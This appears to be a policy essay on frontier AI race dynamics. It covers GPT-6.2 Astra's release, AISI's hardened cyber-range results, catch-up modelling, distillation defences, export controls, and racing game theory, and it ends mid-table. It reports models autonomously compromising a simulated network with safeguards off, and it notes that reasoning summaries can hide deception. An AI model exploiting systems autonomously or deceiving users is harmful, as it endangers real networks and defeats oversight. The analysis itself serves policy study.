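GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the market lost no existing capability. OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, the new version of its cheaper model, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first upgrade to GPT-6 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, depending on the intended date.

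By then Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the published results for Fable 5.2 leave out nine tasks that involved a fallback model. If the comparison OpenAI chose is roughly right, the company kept its position on this kind of work despite shelving one model. But a delay of a few weeks is only a mild test of whether withholding a model weakens a developer, because OpenAI could meanwhile keep selling a very strong model.

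GPT-6.2 Astra is also more dangerous in some respects than the model it replaced. OpenAI called it its most capable model for cyber work and tightened its safeguards against risky requests. It scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of exploit writing. OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same "Critical" rating for cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released outside the company with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. These ratings cover what the model can do, so they don't show whether it stays within its authorised scope any better than GPT-6.1 Astra did.

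### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI had been building a harder test, Zero Energy, since the spring. Its earlier test, The Last Ones, simulated a small, poorly defended network with a route that the designers had planted for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted route and much stronger protection. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

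On 1 December AISI reported that two models had completed a test in which the goal was to take control of the computers in a fictional company's research department by recovering an administrator's scrambled password.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
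| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier simulations.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so a customer would not get the same results from the versions on sale. A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep off limits, although they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore started from "a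 position of assumed compromise".

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists further limits of the test. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies' systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was also no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection.

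Even with these limits, much has changed since April, when Mythos Preview was the only model that could complete an attack on a weakly defended network and its developer refused to sell it. By the end of November, OpenAI was selling two models that could break into a much better defended network if the models' safeguards failed. AISI has not yet reported results for other developers' models on Zero Energy, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's rivals have caught up.

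Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He also expected open models with skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Astra was released on 3 September, so that lag would end between January and March.

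## How much time does a leader gain by stopping?

Haigh's forecast projects today's lag forward, but followers today can learn from a leader that is still advancing. If the leader stopped, they would have less and less to copy, and closing the last of the gap could take them much longer.

### Withholding, slowing and halting

A leader can withhold a finished model, slow its work on the next one, or halt development. These choices affect rivals differently, though people often discuss them as one policy.

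A leader that withholds a model can continue its own research, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview and went on to build Mythos 5. Withholding keeps rivals from distilling the model, but it doesn't stop theft or staff departures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that longer delays before release would probably preserve America's real lead. If Chinese developers gain about six months by following American ones, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

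A leader that slows development also has fewer new methods to leak and a weaker next model to sell or lose. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests several rules that the American government could impose. One would require companies to spend 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let them use only AI models at least nine months old in their research. Cutting research computing slows progress less than proportionally. Under the square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a company that cuts it by 90% still progresses at about a third of its old speed.

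A leader that halts creates nothing new to copy, but rivals can still copy what it already has. The simplest halt that the AI Futures Project proposes would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, so rivals could keep buying answers from the leader's models and training their own models on them.

All of these policies leave the other two routes open. A rival can still do its own research on its own chips, and any developer that reaches the capability can publish the weights.

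### Why the last part takes longest

The published lags of three to ten months measure how long ago the frontier was at a follower's current level. A leader deciding whether to stop needs to know the follower's catch-up time, meaning how long the follower would take to reach the leader if the leader stopped today. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, draws a similar distinction between a backward-looking and a forward-looking gap.

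The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, connects the two with an equation for the follower's progress:

dF_B/dt = a_B e^(γ_B t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B)

- F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The scale runs from 0, for AI that automates the engineering work in AI research, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
- t is time in months, so dF_B/dt is the follower's progress per month.
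- a_B is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, for a follower at capability 0.
- γ_B is the monthly growth rate of its research capacity. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity, which grows with its square root, doubles every year.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is how much the follower's own AI speeds up its research, compared with AI at capability 0. This ratio rises to 10 at the top of the scale.
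- δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and the rest is diffusion. If the follower overtakes the leader, diffusion stops.

The equation is easier to understand if the follower's own research stays at a constant speed. Suppose the gap is 100 points when the leader stops, the follower's own research covers 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes the gap at a rate of 13.3% a month.

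| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Own research, points a month | Diffusion, points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower takes twelve months to close the gap, twice its six-month lag, because diffusion slows as less is left to copy. It starts at 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed. Instead it covers 69 points in the first six months and 31 in the next six, because by the end it is doing nearly all the work itself.

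With constant own research a and an initial gap G, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a.

Here u is the ratio of the follower's rate of progress from diffusion to its rate of progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, its catch-up time is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times its lag. If the follower copies nothing, u is 0 and the catch-up time equals the lag. In the example, u is 3.9 and the catch-up time is twice the lag.

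If the leader halts, the follower reaches today's frontier in 12 months instead of six, so the leader gains six months. The gain is smaller for a capability that the leader passed some time ago. For example, the follower gets halfway across the gap in 3.8 months instead of 3. Halting therefore gains little time for a leader worried about something it has already built. It gains much more time on capabilities that nobody has built yet, because the follower must eventually find those without help.

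### Where the 12 months come from

In the full equation, the follower's own research speeds up as its chips and AI improve. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, this follower catches up in 12 months.

However, the calculation assumed the 12 months. The AI Futures Project had estimated that America's lead over China was about 4 to 8 months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted. Gan took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from these estimates and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. The 81% is therefore not a measurement, and it is sensitive to the lag. In the simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

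This is a single-author working paper, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do. But the reason catch-up time exceeds the lag applies beyond this scenario, provided that diffusion shrinks as the gap narrows.

The 12-month gain also depends on the follower being very weak at research. Gan varies the follower's research strength while keeping the six-month lag. In every row except the last, the follower also starts at the same total speed, so when its own research is stronger, less of that speed comes from diffusion.

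| Computing power that would match the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12 months |
| about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | none | 6 months |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. It starts six months behind but catches up in less time than that, because it has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

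80,000 Hours estimates that China has about 6% of America's computing power, which is closer to the second row than the first. The first row therefore looks too favourable to a leader worried about China. At 6%, the catch-up time would be about nine months.

Stopping gains even nine months only if all the leading American developers halt together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly matched an OpenAI model released 47 days earlier. By the same calculation, if one company halted alone, a rival 47 days behind with equal computing power would catch up in about six weeks.

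### The water-skier

Some experts think that followers would slow down almost automatically. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared America to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it, who slows when the boat does. The Hindustan Times adds that a skier may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison suggests that President Trump is wrong to argue that rules to slow American AI would let China take the lead.

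mtslive's *America First* takes the argument a step further. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, America could slow the whole world's AI without a treaty. The essay admits that this is speculation, and asks for a measure of how much of each foreign model comes from American ones.

When a leader slows down, its followers may slow down too. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because followers gain from more than distillation. They can also wait until somebody else has shown that a method works, or buy last year's training data for a fraction of its original price. Building on the Institute for Progress's figures, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without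 these advantages.

AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* finds a precedent in Chris Miller's history of the chip industry. A Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled American chip and told them to copy it exactly, and Miller argues that this approach kept the Soviet Union permanently behind. Chinese equivalents of new American AI products now arrive roughly four to six months later. We would expect this steady delay from developers who depend on copying, but a developer working independently with fewer chips could also show it.

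In Gan's equation, a water-skier is a follower that does no research of its own. It never fully closes the gap with the leader, but at the 13.3% rate used above it would close 80% of the gap within a year. A dangerous capability may lie within that 80%, so a leader that wants to prevent unsafe releases can't rely on staying ahead.

Chinese developers also do their own research. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra agrees with Lambert that copied answers are mainly a starting point, and says the real jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* expects China to reach advanced AI within a handful of years whatever America does, partly because DeepSeek has built a strong team from home-grown talent.

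Any agreement to pause faces a problem because a follower's own research also becomes more powerful as it gets more chips. If Gan's leader and follower both paused for a year while their data centres kept growing, and then only the follower resumed, it would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

AI could speed up followers' research too. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers are closest to American ones in programming by AI agents, and that AI research is mostly software work. A follower that has copied a very good programming model could use it to build the next model independently. But according to the Hindustan Times, researchers at Chinese laboratories suspect that AI which builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

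Epoch AI also doubts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can make up for the difference by learning from the leader. Even if the follower understood a new method on the day it was released, it would still have to train a new model, which might take three months.

Gan's results suggest that a follower could overtake a leader that waited long enough but still lose the race. In the main example, the follower passes a leader that halts for 36 months, but the leader then restarts with all the chips it has accumulated and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower in this example never changes its plans in response to the halt. A real follower might invest more once it saw a chance to lead, or it might slow down too, as the AI Futures Project hopes China would.

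Followers would probably slow down if the leader stopped, as the water-skier comparison implies, but there is little reason to think they would stop too. They might reproduce most of the leader's existing work in a few months, but take years to go beyond it.

### How slowing down can raise the total risk

A leader that slows down without halting can stay ahead as long as it advances faster than the follower could through its own research alone. In the 100-point example, the leader was advancing 16.7 points a month. If it halves that speed, the gap shrinks until it settles at about 37 points. If the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12.

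Gan also estimates how different ways of slowing down affect the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Either developer can cause such a catastrophe. Both using very capable AI and training stronger AI create risk, and accumulated safety research reduces it. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from the bottom of the scale to the top. If the calculation leaves out the follower, the leader has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way, a figure the AI Futures Project had offered as an example.

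Capping the leader's risk in any month lowers that number to 65%, and restricting the leader to older AI models for research lowers it to 68%. But when Gan includes a follower that keeps racing, both rules make a catastrophe more likely than if nobody had slowed down.

| What the leader does | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Total | Total if the danger continues after the first finish |
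|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Stays under a monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older AI for research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of computing on progress and 25% on safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Halts for 12 months and serves customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |

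(Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

Both rules slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, where AI is most dangerous. The follower doesn't slow down, so it gets close to the leader there. The world then has two developers running extremely dangerous systems instead of one, and for longer. The follower is also less careful, since Gan assumes that its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's full-speed rate. Under the risk ceiling, the danger from the follower rises by more than the danger from the leader falls.

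Limiting research to a fixed 5% of computing power spreads the delay over the whole period. The leader spends more of the extra time at lower capability levels, where the danger is smaller, and reaches the highest level with more safety knowledge.

The AI Futures Project prefers the opposite schedule, with most of the delay coming late, when AI is capable enough to help with safety research. It regards a well-run risk ceiling as the best of its proposals. But it accepts that spending more time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. The choice therefore depends on how fast followers copy, which nobody has measured.

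The result also depends on whether the danger from both developers ends when the first one reaches the top of the scale. Gan's main calculation assumes that it does, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone, so slowing the leader prolongs the danger. If the danger continues until the follower finishes too, the two rules no longer raise the total risk, as the last column shows, but nearly every policy in that column ends in catastrophe.

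Although these percentages aren't forecasts, they show that a government can't judge a rule for slowing AI only by its effect on the companies that obey it.

### What the leader does with the time

The last two rows of the table describe halts of the same length. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 71% if the leader gives all its computing power to customers during the halt, and to 29% if it does safety research instead. This difference comes partly from the assumption that each year of safety research at the normal rate of effort cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. If safety research were much less productive, a halt would achieve much less.

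The leader may also need the follower to use its safety research. If the danger lasts until both developers finish, a 12-month halt spent on safety research leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, because the follower still finishes with poor safeguards. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would fall to 47%. The leader would then have a strong reason to publish its safety research, even if it kept its other methods secret.

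Time can also be used for defence, as when Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to repair their software. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly values a longer American lead because it gives time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations with other countries.

But a leader may never feel far enough ahead to use its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes meeting people in Washington who wanted tighter export controls and less distillation first, so that America could slow down more comfortably. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

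The AI Futures Project suggests spending some of the time on security. American companies can't yet keep a determined foreign state out of their computers, so a leader that races to a very powerful model might have it stolen soon after training. If the leader slowed down and improved its security first, it might have a longer lead when it built that model.

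## Can a leader make its work harder to copy?

A leader can protect its lead without slowing down. It can hide how its model reasons, close the accounts of suspected copiers, guard its files better and sell only to customers it has checked. It can also ask its government to keep chips from foreign rivals. These measures all cost money or drive away customers, and most of them work against only some rivals.

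### Defences against distillation

Distillers most want a model's chain of thought, so OpenAI and Anthropic show customers only a summary of it. The summary roughly explains how the model reached its answer but leaves out most of the steps a student model would learn from. According to the Hindustan Times, an exploit found in August 2026 gave Chinese firms access to the full reasoning, and both companies moved to close it.

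Two months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three of them. Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans persistent abusers or caps their usage. Anthropic says the classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. It also charges for requests Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost distillers money.

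Anthropic calls the evidence early. A company can count only the copying it detects, so a distiller that has learned to avoid detection looks the same as one that has given up. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also reports a fall in reasoning tokens, not exchanges. If exchanges fell by as much, a 90% cut, the low end of Anthropic's range, would leave about 19 million of the 190 million that Anthropic counted between March and July. That is more than the 16 million in its February report, which Lambert thought enough to help a follower. A 99% cut, the high end, would leave about 2 million, far fewer than in the February report.

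The Hindustan Times reports that these measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, and that the company has said they may not keep working. Copiers can also buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations with a model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this is much harder to prevent, because those customers did nothing suspicious.

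Imitators can also copy a different developer. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become so difficult to use. One leader's defences therefore achieve much less if another developer sells a similar model with weaker defences.

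Researchers have also tried changing a model's answers so that a "student" model trained on them learns less. One method lowered a student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also lowered the accuracy of the original "teacher" model by 20%, which paying customers would notice. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show that the method can look effective or ineffective depending on how capable the testers assume the copier is. They warn that a company or regulator relying on a narrow test could feel safer than it is.

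Defences can also damage customers' trust. In June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden limits on using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users wouldn't be told when the safeguards made the model less effective, and that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An honest customer who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the model or a safeguard was responsible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that, after a backlash, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

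### Protecting the weights

A rival that steals a model's weights has no need to distil it. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American think tank RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take an easy opportunity but don't invest much in one target.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
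- SL4: the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5: the same agencies' top-priority operations.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models could help expert teams build weapons deadlier than past pandemics, or could do the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic itself promises "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security, and logs of all critical development work, which AI will search for signs of intruders or disloyal staff, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. For less dangerous models, it expects its existing protections to be enough against opportunistic theft.

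So a company that takes theft seriously recommends an industry-wide standard that it won't commit to meeting on its own. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state.

Strong security also inconveniences the people who build the models. Anthropic recommends that, at the highest capability level, developers restrict what even their chief executive and most trusted engineers can do with a model. Researchers who need permission to see each other's code will probably work more slowly.

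### Choosing the customers

Selling a model only to vetted users stops strangers from using it to cause harm and makes it harder for rivals to collect its answers to train their own models. Anthropic's September report mentioned no attempts to distil the Mythos models, which only selected organisations could use.

The method works best with few customers. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of letting a rival collect the model's answers, through a careless employee or a stolen password. With 5 customers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 40, roughly the number that received Mythos Preview, it is 33%. Adding customers lets more people defend themselves, but it also gives copiers more ways to get the model's answers.

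Restricting a model to a short list of vetted users excludes many people with good reasons to use it. Project Glasswing favoured the makers of widely used software over hospitals and regional banks. Anthropic uses a milder form of vetting for its ordinary models. Anyone can buy access, but only trusted users are exempt from some of the classifiers. This shuts out fewer people, but a distiller can still buy access to the ordinary version.

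Excluding a whole country, as Anthropic does with China, is an even cruder measure. It shuts out honest Chinese customers and did not stop the laboratories, which got in through false accounts.

### Withholding chips

Governments control chip exports, so a developer can only lobby for restrictions. The United States and the Netherlands have blocked sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours, which argues for tighter controls, says that the United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year.

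Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, made for gaming and design, that perform just below the legal limit. In 2025, four engineers packed hard drives of training data in their suitcases and flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. But enforcement can work. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits for chip exports, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

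Such permits don't affect a company that rents chips abroad, because it doesn't import the chips. American guidance in June 2026 did little about renting. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.

A rule that took effect on 19 November went much further. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If the data centre won't identify its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew.

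The export controls largely burden companies outside both China and the United States. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to identify their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not allow. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for the first time. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have computing power they can't sell.

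### Delays in China

Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources said better defences against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power abroad, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, which could delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

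These claims are plausible but hard to check. The rule was days old when Zhipu missed its date, so it can't have caused much of that delay. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of Zhipu's existing model, and a project that large could run late for ordinary technical reasons. Moonshot's estimate is for a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Officials will decide licence requests case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot is also looking for chips to rent in Europe. It denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

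Zhipu also had an alternative ready, GLM-5.4, which it released in the week the delay became public. The company says this smaller model performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation hurt sooner than the loss of rented chips. Copied answers mostly help with post-training, in which developers refine a model between flagship releases, whereas losing rented chips hurts the large pretraining runs that produce the flagships.

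| Measure | Effect on imitation | Effect on independent development |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation defences | Reduce the supply of copied answers | None directly |
| Security of weights | Blocks the quickest way to get a finished model | None |
| Vetted access | Keeps most rivals from querying the model | None directly |
| Chip and rental controls | Slow the training that must follow copying | Slow it most |

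In the 100-point example based on Gan's equation, the follower catches up 12 months after the leader halts. Halving either the rate of copying or the follower's own research raises this to about 16 months. But if the leader keeps advancing, halving the rate of copying eventually doubles the gap, while halving the follower's research widens it by only about 13%. A leader that intends to stop therefore has more reason to care about the follower's access to chips than one that intends to keep racing.

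### The rival next door

None of these measures does much against a rich company in the leader's own country. Such a company can pay for its own reinforcement learning, so it loses little when a competitor hides its model's reasoning. It is also unlikely to steal weights, because it could be prosecuted at home, so better security makes little difference to it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 just 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon to have copied it.

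Export controls don't restrict an American competitor's chip purchases at home. 80,000 Hours points out that American companies are short of chips too, so other customers, mostly American, buy the ones that don't go to China. This is a good answer to the complaint that export controls waste chips, but it also means that if a cautious leader's most dangerous competitor is American, the controls could slightly increase that competitor's supply.

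### What secrecy hides

Measures that make a leader's work harder to copy also make it harder for outsiders to check. A researcher who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning may miss signs that it is deceiving its users. Safety findings can reveal training methods, so a company has a reason to keep the findings secret. If a developer uses its most dangerous model only internally, outsiders may not know it exists.

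Anthropic tries to address this concern by publishing Risk Reports with sensitive details about its training methods removed, and it aims to have independent experts review the reports. This is a reasonable compromise, since reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see details that Anthropic withholds from rivals. Review helps only if the reviewers see enough to be able to disagree with the company and are free to say so publicly. The public still has to trust Anthropic and the reviewers about the removed details.

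### Does exclusion make rivals stronger?

China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the distillation allegations to contain China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese developers' quieter move toward domestic chips may matter more. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems that use its Ascend chips, and DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on them. The Hindustan Times argues that American companies may regret cutting off their imitators, because a China that depends on distillation may be better for America than one that reaches the frontier by itself.

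This is a serious problem for a leader that hopes to pause one day, because a pause gains less time against a follower that has its own chips and methods.

But Chinese developers would probably seek independence even if American companies sold to them freely. When the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off, to protect the country's own chip industry. ByteDance renounced distillation months before Anthropic announced its new defences. Exclusion may speed up a change that was already under way.

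It is also unclear how soon independence will come. Nvidia's new Rubin chip does 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. If he is right, the best time for the United States to use its lead is soon.

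### What the lead is for

A longer lead doesn't make anyone safer if the leader uses it to race. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, estimated that America was six to nine months ahead of China and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way would want to defend even a twelve-month lead.

Exclusion can do some good even if the leader never slows down. Chinese developers publish most of their best models, so delaying them also delays when criminals can download a dangerous capability without safeguards. This gives defenders longer to repair their systems using the leader's model, if the leader gives them access. But a leader that doesn't slow down will also reach the next dangerous capability sooner than one that uses the extra months for testing, and defences against copying don't protect people from the leader's own mistakes.

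## Why do developers race when all of them fear the outcome?

Some heads of leading AI companies say they would rather slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement should be so hard to get.

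A company might race because it gains from racing whatever its rivals do, so their promises to stop won't make it stop. Or it might race only because it expects its rivals to race, and would stop if it believed their promises to stop. Economists and philosophers have modeled both situations, and how easily rivals can copy each other matters in both.

### How a narrow lead cuts safety

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. Each team wants to finish first and can skimp on safety to do so. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

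A version with two teams shows how this works. It needs three quantities:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety, s, is the chance that a team's AI doesn't cause a disaster, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus safety finishes first.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing, also from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

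Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect s(1 − e). The follower could instead win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and would then expect about s − Δ. It gains by doing this whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford without losing the race is therefore

s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as e.

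If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower expects a payoff of 0.4 whether it lets the leader win or cuts its own safety to win, so it has no reason to cut. If the leader raised its safety to 0.9, the follower could expect 0.45 from losing and nearly 0.5 from winning, so it would cut its safety to win. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

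Imitation raises the follower's capability without changing the leader's. In this example, the leader's safety falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 of lead that the follower removes by copying. This can lead to disaster even if the follower releases nothing, because the danger comes from the AI that the leader builds in a hurry.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. If each team thought a rival's safe victory was nearly as good as its own (e = 0.1), a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. If each thought a rival's victory was as bad as a disaster, safety would reach only 0.4 even with the wide lead.

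Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other. A team that knows its rival is close behind can see that taking precautions could lose it the race. But teams in this kind of model choose their level of safety once and can't react to what others do. A company might behave differently if it could see its rival slow down and do the same.

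### When both companies would rather slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a race. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

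A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally. Development costs nothing, so the danger is the only reason to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own. They compare a race, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research. Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures the danger of racing from the point where capability and safety are level. If the real risk is constant, the effective hazard equals that risk.

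| Effective hazard | What can last | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
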